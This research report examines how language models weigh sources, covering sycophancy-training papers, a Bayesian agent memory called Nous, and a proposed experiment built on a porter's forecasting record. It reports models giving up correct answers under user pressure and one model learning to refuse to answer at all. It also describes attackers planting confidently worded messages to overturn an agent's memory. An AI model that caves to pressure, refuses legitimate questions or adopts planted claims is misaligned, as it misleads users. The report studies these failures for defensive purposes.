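Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained models to use a source's record. Their models answer a question after reading the answers of other models, called peers. The first experiments used two peers, one right in all five earlier rounds and one wrong in all five. Small models trained with rewards for correct final answers did well with these peers, but mostly without relying on the record. The researchers swapped the peers at test time, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. When the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on math problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 37 questions, which would make the drop two questions. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

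Ignoring a peer's record is sometimes reasonable, because anyone who can check a worked solution should accept a correct one, even from a peer who has always been wrong before. But the last figure shows that the model often wasn't checking. In Guan's village, models did use the forecasters' records, perhaps because the prompt gave them nothing else to judge by.

Epistemic Context Learning separates judging which peers are reliable from answering the question. In the first step, the model sees only the past rounds and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Training rewards the model in the first step for naming the reliable peer. Zhou and colleagues found that when a model did everything in one step, adding the same reward cut its accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it learned to guess the reliable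 peer from the current answers.

They tested the method on harder exams with four peers. In one version, the peers were ordinary models of varying ability. In the other, one peer was always right and three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers gave only their final answers, first without the peers' history and then with the two-step method.

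| Model | Ordinary peers | Deceptive peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 67.8 / 71.1 | 70.0 / 82.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6 / 86.7 | 85.6 / 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.2 / 85.6 | 84.4 / 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 / 85.6 | 91.1 / 96.7 |

The three larger models had no extra training and worked in two steps. With 90 questions, each question counts for 1.1 points, so most of the differences with ordinary peers are too small to interpret. The gains with deceptive peers are clearer, but the design makes them easy to achieve, since a model that identifies the honest peer can copy all of that peer's answers and score 100%.

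Unlike most remedies, this one helps the model distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%, so the model was now relying on the peers' record. It may have relied on that record too much. By the formula for coin tosses, five right answers out of five justify estimating a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the next answer will be right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of trusting a peer that later fails or that an attacker takes over.

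### Training to resist and to accept

Training against sycophancy usually gives the model no record to consult. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), each training pair consists of a plain question and the same question from a user who prefers a wrong answer. One version of the method uses the model's own response to the plain question as the target for both. This teaches the model to answer as if the user had expressed no preference, which is about right when the user gives no reason for it. But none of the pairs include a user who is right and has a good reason, so they can't teach the model when to defer to the user.

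Other methods have made models reject users who were right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with the user supplying the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections, while those trained with the paper's own method accepted 65% to 80%. The user in this test added "I am not sure" and gave no evidence, so a low acceptance rate isn't clearly a fault. Judging it requires knowing how often the same model accepts a wrong answer offered in the same words.

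Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, made that comparison. They had two small models argue about trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so that every conversation branched into a tree. Each reply y received the score

$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'} s(y')$$

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the replies that came directly after it. A reply therefore earned credit for steering the conversation toward the truth. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives. In their balanced version, the better reply held firm in half the examples and gave way in the other half.

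The table shows percent accuracy when the other speaker challenged a right answer with a wrong one, and then when they challenged a wrong answer with the right one.

| Model | Original | Trained only to resist | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25 / 66 | 65 / 22 | 53 / 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 / 59 | 55 / 19 | 62 / 60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 / 62 | 51 / 14 | 80 / 69 |

A model that never changed its answer would score 100 on resisting bad corrections and 0 on accepting good ones, and a model that always changed its answer would score the reverse. Both would average 50, so only a model that can tell good corrections from bad ones can average more. After balanced training, the three models averaged 56, 61 and 75. After training only to resist, they averaged 44, 37 and 32, worse than before. The largest model didn't become better at resisting, and in some runs it learned to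 refuse to answer questions at all.

Balanced training therefore raised discrimination, but not by teaching the models to judge the speaker. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96% accuracy whether the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama would change its answer. Only two of their measures mattered: the probabilities the model gave to its old answer and to the proposed one. The speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. Comparing a claim with stored knowledge works well for trivia, where that knowledge is usually sound, but it would have led a model to reject the news of Maduro's capture.

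*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended balanced training to three rounds of persuasion. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99% of corrections on exam questions but also gave up 97% of its right answers, so it hardly distinguished true messages from false ones. GPT-4o accepted 85% and gave up 51%. With balanced training, Llama's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from 4% to 77%, and Tan and colleagues report that it also became more receptive to corrections. But the true and false messages used the same kinds of appeal, including expert endorsements and statistics, so the model couldn't tell them apart by the type of source they cited. This training too, therefore, probably taught it to consult its own knowledge.

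*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how models weigh support, because it contrasts pressure with evidence. The researchers challenged a model's right answers by saying "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, and corrected its wrong answers with a reference note. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a fact-checking test, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often after training to withstand pressure, but it also learned from the note 54 points less often. Training on both kinds of example at once improved both behaviors in nine of 16 combinations of model and test.

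The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that its size also depends on how much the model may write before answering. A challenge that contains no information can prompt a model to correct itself if the model has enough space to reason.

Before any training, all four of Ma and colleagues' models learned 7 to 15 points less from a note when the user presented its content as a personal opinion, so they did distinguish between a document and a user. But every note supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly. The tests of BASIL's fine-tuning, BeliefTrack's reinforcement learning and the training against repeated documents have a similar limitation, because they contained no opinion, remark or extra copy that deserved any weight.

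### A memory that limits weak sources

Another approach moves the weighing of evidence out of the model and into a program. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* describes Nous, a memory for agents that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. When a statement arrives, a language model extracts the claim and Nous records its surprisal. It then updates by Bayes's theorem, using a number r for the reliability of the statement. With n possible values, the claimed value gains on each of the others by a factor of

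$$\frac{(n-1)\,r}{1-r}$$

which is the likelihood ratio that Guo and colleagues derived for their predictor.

Suppose a coding assistant's memory assigns a 95% probability to a project using the database PostgreSQL and 5% to it using MongoDB. A source then states that the project uses MongoDB. The surprisal of that statement is −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits, whatever the source. Let r be the probability that the source is right. If r is 0.96, the ratio r/(1 − r) is 24 and the probability of MongoDB rises to 56%. If r is 0.2, the ratio is 1/4 and the probability falls to 1.3%.

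Nous first estimated r from the wording, giving about 0.95 to confident statements and 0.23 to hedged ones. On 48 invented scenarios in which a fact changed or people contradicted each other, Nous identified the current value every time. Keeping the newest statement was right in 67% of cases, and a language model that read all the statements was right in 90%. On ordinary conversations, where contradictions were rare, the same kind of update had made no real difference. The invented scenarios also suited the method, because confident speakers in them tended to be right. In 12 further scenarios where the false statements were the confident ones, Nous was wrong every time.

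Attackers can write confidently too, and a planted message that began "Confirmed" and ended "verified" received an average reliability of 0.96. Nous therefore also assigns a reliability to the channel through which a statement arrives, such as a web page, and uses the lower of the two. In a simulation with the web channel capped at 0.2, even 50 planted statements failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted ones, whereas they always succeeded without the cap.

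The cap works so well because, with two possible values, the formula treats any statement with an r below 0.5 as evidence *against* its own claim, so each planted message strengthened the belief it contradicted. That is the right response to a habitual liar, but a web page of unknown quality should leave the belief roughly where it was. The protection also depends on the number of possible values. With ten, an r of 0.2 gives a ratio of 2.25 in favor of the claim, and enough copies would eventually overturn the belief, because the formula treats each copy as an independent report.

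The cap helps Nous discriminate between channels, but it also makes Nous less likely to accept anything from a weak channel, including true corrections. When a reliable source had to go through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy on the contradictory scenarios fell from 100% to 54%. The cap also fails if a trusted tool passes on the attacker's text, unless the system tracks where that text came from, which Nous doesn't yet do. All of these tests used synthetic data, and a person assigned each channel's reliability.

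To handle facts that go out of date, Nous gradually moves each belief toward equal probabilities. Halfway there, the 95% belief in PostgreSQL would be 72.5%, and a report of a change would shift it more easily. This resembles the vague prior that an ideal reasoner should hold about matters that may have changed, but the experiments never used this feature.

### What developers ask for

Developers also publish rules about how their models should treat different parties. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of the document as a "Chain of Command", which gives every instruction a level of authority and determines which one applies when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the levels in an early-2025 version were, from highest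 to lowest, platform, developer, user, guideline and "Untrusted Text".

This ranking covers whose instructions a model should follow. It would be a poor guide to whose claims to believe, since a user outranks a railway's website but usually knows less about its trains. Refusing to take instructions from web pages protects the model against hidden commands and need not make it worse at learning facts from those pages. Training on this rule would do harm if it made the model suspicious of everything on the page, which is one suggested cause of Gemini's doubts about the present.

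A published rule is evidence of what a developer wants, but models may not follow it. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of the Spec that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" the document. Shapira and colleagues argue that developers who want less sycophantic models need to specify what deference is appropriate, but their paper doesn't settle how much weight each source should get.

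General advice on weighing sources probably won't be enough. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, a checklist of specific errors improved discrimination more than a plain instruction to verify the statistics. A written rule would likely need similar detail, such as what makes a website reliable on a given subject, when two reports count as one, and which facts are likely to have changed since training.

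## What an experiment would need to settle the question

A developer who trains a model to weigh sources needs a way to test whether the training worked. Neither Guan's experiment nor that of Schuster and colleagues can show whether a model follows a source's track record or its reputation when the two disagree. Guan's forecasters had only track records, and the agencies invented by Schuster and colleagues had only reputations. Many other tests contain only false claims, so a model could pass them by rejecting every new claim.

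### One trial, from prompt to score

A prompt could describe a lamp at a port that shows one color each night. The lamp is blue on 70% of nights and green, red or yellow on 10% each. The prompt would also list a porter's predictions for 20 earlier nights beside the colors that appeared. He was right on 18 of them, and the prompt would specify that when he is wrong, he names one of the other three colors at random. Tonight he says green, and the model has to predict what color the lamp will show.

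The formula for coin tosses gives an estimated accuracy, r, of 19/22, or about 86%, after 18 right answers out of 20. With four options, the likelihood ratio is 3r/(1 − r), which is 19. The odds of green rise from 1/9 to 19/9, so the model's belief in green should rise from 10% to 68%, and it should answer green.

To score the trial, researchers ask the question 100 times without tonight's prediction and 100 times with it. If the share of green answers rises from 10% to 60%, the log-odds of green increase by 2.6. The correct increase is ln 19, or 2.9.

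That looks like good judgment, but a second trial could show otherwise. It is identical except that the porter was right on only 5 of the 20 nights, which is no better than guessing. The likelihood ratio is now about 1.1, so belief in green should rise only from 10% to 11%. If the share of green answers rises to 30% anyway, the log-odds have increased by 1.35 when they should have increased by 0.12.

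The model's response changed by 1.25 between the two trials when it should have changed by 2.83, so the porter's record had about 44% of the influence it should have had. The model also leaned toward whatever color he named. Two prompts are too few to establish this, since a share of 60% from 100 answers has a margin of error of about 10 points. A real experiment would repeat the pair with many different towns, objects and names.

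The first 100 answers are necessary because a model may not adopt the 70% and 10% in the prompt as its own prior. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that base models gave a stated base rate too little weight, and that after later training, models in five of six families gave it too much. The correct change in log-odds does not depend on the prior, so scoring requires only the model's own starting point.

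### The factors to cross

The full experiment would independently vary the source's record, the source's title and the model's prior confidence, and it would include both true and false claims.

The experiment needs to test several levels of prior confidence because the right answer depends on it. If the lamp is blue on 97% of nights and green on 1%, the good porter's prediction of green should raise belief in green to only 16%, and the model should still answer blue. If the lamp is blue on 40% of nights and green on 20%, the same prediction should raise belief in green to 83%, and the model should answer green.

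An average over questions of mixed difficulty can hide a large effect on the hard ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often 11 frontier models changed their verdicts on moral vignettes after a user disagreed. When the user gave a fairly confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often overall, but 91.7 points more often on the ten vignettes where its repeated answers had been most divided. A test made up mostly of easy questions would have missed most of that effect.

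In the invented port, a true prediction of green looks identical to a false one, so a model can't do better than the evidence allows, and stored knowledge can't help it. But an invented port can't test whether a model gives up an outdated fact that it learned in training, so the experiment also needs real facts that have changed since the training cutoff. For example, if an agency has a new director, the true claim names her and the false claim names a deputy who never got the job.

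The two claims should have about the same surprisal for the model, which researchers can arrange by trying several candidates for the false name. They should also check that, without any context, the model gives the old director's name. If the model still accepts the true name more often than the false one from the same source, something other than the source revealed which name is true, perhaps training text more recent than the developer stated.

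The news-site benchmark of Ashkinaze and colleagues comes closest to the design needed. It paired reliable and unreliable sites with true and false figures at random, which separates the effects of the site and the figure. But random pairing also made reliable sites no more likely than unreliable ones to be right within the test, so a model that saw the correct answers would have good reason to start ignoring reliability. A better design would include all four combinations in realistic proportions, so that a source with 90% accuracy makes a false claim one time in ten.

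*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) varied whether the stated reliability of a task description was accurate. In one version, the prompt gave a reliability of p and the description was irrelevant with probability 1 − p, so the stated figure was true. In another, the prompt gave a reliability of 50% or 90%, but every description was relevant, so a model that trusted that figure would have discounted good information.

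### What four policies predict

Suppose the experiment adds a second source, the port's commissioner, whose title carries more prestige than the porter's. Each source has a good record (18 of 20 correct) in some trials and a chance-level record (5 of 20) in others. The table shows the answer a model would give under each of four simple policies when the source says green and the lamp is usually blue. In the last column, the commissioner has been wrong on all 20 nights and says blue instead.

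| Policy | Commissioner, good record | Commissioner, chance record | Porter, good record | Porter, chance record | Commissioner, always wrong, says blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject whatever is improbable | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue | No change |
| Copy the context | Green | Green | Green | Green | Surer of blue |
| Trust prestigious labels | Green | Green | Blue | Blue | Surer of blue |
| Track reliability | Green | Blue | Green | Blue | Less sure of blue |

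Trusting labels and tracking reliability produce different answers when the commissioner's record is no better than chance and the porter's is good, but the same answers when the commissioner has the good record and the porter the poor one. Together, the four green predictions distinguish all four policies.

The last column is a stricter test because the correct response is so unlike the others. The model should become less sure of its answer when the source agrees with it, which only a model that tracks reliability would do. A source that has been wrong 20 times out of 20 has an estimated accuracy of 1/22, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/7. When that source says blue, the model's belief in blue should fall from 70% to 25%, leaving all four colors equally likely.

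### Separating discrimination from bias

Real models will probably mix these policies, so their adoption rates will fall somewhere between the table's predictions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how ready they are to say yes. Let R be the rate at which a model adopts claims from reliable sources and W the rate for weak ones. Then

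$$d'=z(R)-z(W),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(R)+z(W)]$$

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination. The second, c, measures bias, and it is negative for a model that adopts claims readily and positive for one that resists them.

A single score can hide differences in how models behave. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

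The adoption rates that Shapira and colleagues published for two Claude models illustrate the calculation. They didn't calculate d′ or c, so the values in those two columns were calculated for this report.

| Model | Credible source | User | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 21% | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 78% | 1.28 | −1.41 |

On this measure too, the less sycophantic model is worse at distinguishing claims it should accept from claims it should resist. Sonnet 5 follows most users because it has a strong bias toward adopting claims. A model that adopted 74% of the claims it should accept and 26% of those it should resist would have the same d′ as Sonnet 5 but no bias.

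These figures can't support a firm ranking of the two models, though. The rates combine questions the model had answered correctly with questions where it needed the correction. The user also serves as the weak source, but the prompt doesn't establish how reliable the user is, and a model may have other reasons to follow its user. Finally, small changes in a rate near 100% cause large changes in z, and therefore in d′. If Sonnet 5's rate for credible sources had been 97%, its d′ would have been 1.11, and at 99% it would have been 1.55.

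d′ becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 500 problems, each with a valid hint in one version and a misleading one in another. Several self-correction methods accepted every valid hint and followed about 8% to 11% of the misleading ones. The paper's own method followed none of the misleading hints but rejected 12% of the valid ones. All of these methods have an infinite d′, so d′ can't rank them without an adjustment. A common adjustment is to add half a case to each count.

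Extreme rates can also hide a change in bias. In *Represented but misread*, models judged whether texts came from an AI, and the prompt put the share of AI texts at either 20% or 80%. In 24 of 72 comparisons, changing the stated share made no difference to bias (c), because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition produced such extreme rates, c shifted reliably every time, while discrimination (d′) did so only three times. Bias in language models can therefore shift without a reliable shift in discrimination, as the theory assumes, provided that the questions don't get the same answer nearly every time.

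Another limit comes from the units of d′. Suppose a model switches whenever a source raises the log-odds of the new answer by more than its original lead, and this lead varies from question to question along a normal curve with standard deviation σ. If reliable sources raise the log-odds by Δ_R and weak ones by Δ_W, then

$$d'=\frac{\Delta_R-\Delta_W}{\sigma}$$

Opus 5 could therefore respond to the difference between sources as strongly as Sonnet 5 does and still have the lower d′, if its confidence varied about 6.6 times as much between questions. That would be a large difference, and nobody has measured whether it exists. An experiment should compare models at matched levels of confidence and report changes in log-odds as well as d′.

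### Right users and wrong users

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) already applies signal detection to pushback. Simulated users challenged seven models on questions that each model answered consistently. The user argued for a wrong answer when the model was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong. The d′ score compares how often the model conceded to correct users and to incorrect ones.

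Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well between users who were right and users who were wrong. Citing a published source made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at discriminating. The source was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the models could not look it up. Instructing the models to revise their answers only on verifiable evidence mostly changed how readily they conceded, and it improved discrimination in only one model.

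Basta and colleagues caution that their d′ describes behavior on the chosen questions and isn't direct evidence that a model recognizes a valid correction. One reason for caution is that users who were right and users who were wrong appeared on different questions. A model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, even when it repeats them consistently, so it could concede more often on those questions without judging the user. The crossed design avoids this problem by pairing each claim with both a reliable source and a weak one.

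Their measure also tests a different ability. A model could tell right users from wrong ones perfectly by reworking each problem after a challenge, without considering who the users were. That ability is valuable, but it doesn't help with news from after the training cutoff, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

People trained to resist misinformation can show the same shift in bias. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites findings that such training may make people more likely to call any statement false, and it used signal detection to check for this in its own participants.

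### Controls

The experiment needs some sources whose accuracy is at chance and some whose accuracy is below it. Without them, researchers couldn't distinguish trust in a source from a general pull toward any suggestion, which Guo and colleagues found in two small models.

As Ravikiran and Vohra point out, a stated accuracy is only a claim in the text, so the experiment should establish the source's reliability through answers the model can check. In the port, the prompt shows which predictions came true. A harder version would list 20 of the source's statements about facts from before the cutoff and have the model judge them from its own knowledge. This is closer to ordinary use, where nobody marks a website's past articles right or wrong.

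Models can also learn a source's reliability during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this with tags, and *Taken out of context* (2023) found it with two invented news outlets. A record of the source's reliability in the prompt is easier to control, because researchers can reverse it without retraining the model.

Experimenters can also test whether a model adjusts when a source becomes less reliable, which no published experiment appears to have done. Suppose the porter was right on all the first 20 nights but on only 5 of the next 20, and tonight he says green. A model that relied only on the first 20 nights would give green a probability of 88%. One that counted all 40 nights equally would give it 35%, and one that relied only on the last 20 would give it 11%. Repeating the test with a second porter, whose 25 right answers were spread evenly over the 40 nights, would show whether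 the model responded to the decline or only to the total.

Labels need care because trusting a title isn't always a mistake. A commissioner may have better access to the lamp's schedule than a porter does. Suppose a reader treats the title as equivalent to ten correct predictions. If the commissioner then gets 5 out of 20 predictions right, which is no better than chance, the reader should estimate his accuracy at 50%, and his prediction of green should raise the reader's belief in green to 25%. With a record of 25 out of 100, the same prediction should raise that belief to only 14%. The title's influence should shrink as the record grows, so a model that keeps following the commissioner after 100 nights is trusting the label too much.

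The prompts must also use the same wording except for the source's title. In Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, models gave up correct answers 41.1% of the time when "a subject expert chose" a wrong option and 12.5% of the time when most people did. Both prompts used the same verb, but in the audit's other prompts a student "guessed" the option, so the audit can't separate the effect of the student's lower standing from that of the weaker verb.

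Each question should appear with its options in both orders and with its wording reversed. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake, so "no" meant opposite things in the two versions. Four of the 16 models they tested this way had looked reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "no". The same preference would make a model look skeptical of every source if the question were always "Is the porter right?"

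An experiment should question the model in more than one way, because its use of new evidence can depend on the question. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B the probability that a coin would land heads and then showed it new tosses. When they asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, the new tosses didn't change its answer. When they asked about the next toss, it revised its answer, giving the stated probability as much weight as 54 observations. An ideal reasoner would use the same probability for both questions. Researchers could compare the model's repeated answers, a probability it states and a choice with consequences, such as which color of flag to order. They should also let the model write full replies, as *Room to Reconsider* recommends.

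Later evidence can show how firmly the model holds its new belief. Suppose the good porter has said green, and a second, independent source then says blue. If that source has done no better than chance, belief in green should fall only from 68% to 66%. If it has been right on 18 of 20 nights, belief in green should fall to 12%. A model that copies the latest message would switch to blue in both cases. Replacing the second prediction with a neutral passage of the same length would show how much of any change comes from reading more text.

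### Results for and against source tracking

With all these conditions, researchers can fit the change in log-odds as

$$\text{shift}=b_0+b_1\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}+b_2\,L$$

where r is the accuracy that the record supports, and L is 1 for the commissioner and 0 for the porter. The first coefficient is the general pull toward any suggestion, the second is the response to the record, and the third is the effect of the title. A perfect tracker would have b₁ = 1 and the other two at 0, apart from whatever small allowance the title deserves. Copying the context would produce a large b₀, trusting labels a large b₂, and rejecting everything improbable would leave all three near 0. In the two trials with the porter, b₀ is about 1.3 and b₁ about 0.44.

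The strongest evidence for source tracking would be a b₁ well above zero that also held for sources that are right less often than chance, for sources whose accuracy declines and for facts that had changed since the cutoff. b₁ need not be 1, since people also respond too weakly to good evidence. If b₁ were near zero when record and title conflict, or if an always-wrong source moved the model toward its answers as strongly as a good one did, the model would not be tracking reliability in this setting. A positive b₁ for invented ports but not for real facts would suggest that the model can use a record, but that the record doesn't override what the model learned in training.

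A low b₁ could mean the model misread the record or failed to use it. Asking the model to estimate the source's accuracy in a separate conversation would help distinguish these cases, because that estimate couldn't influence its answer about the lamp.

Behavior alone can't show how a model arrives at its answers. A model with a high b₁ might represent the porter's reliability and use it wherever he speaks, or it might recognize a probability puzzle and do the arithmetic it learned from textbooks. It might also be supposing that the porter's world is real without believing it is, as people do with a story. Its answers would be the same in each case. Researchers could try to distinguish these cases by swapping the model's internal signals for a good and a bad record between two prompts, as Shih and colleagues did with stated authority. They could also scatter the porter's past predictions through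 a long set of ordinary documents, to test whether the model uses the record when nobody has collected it in one place.
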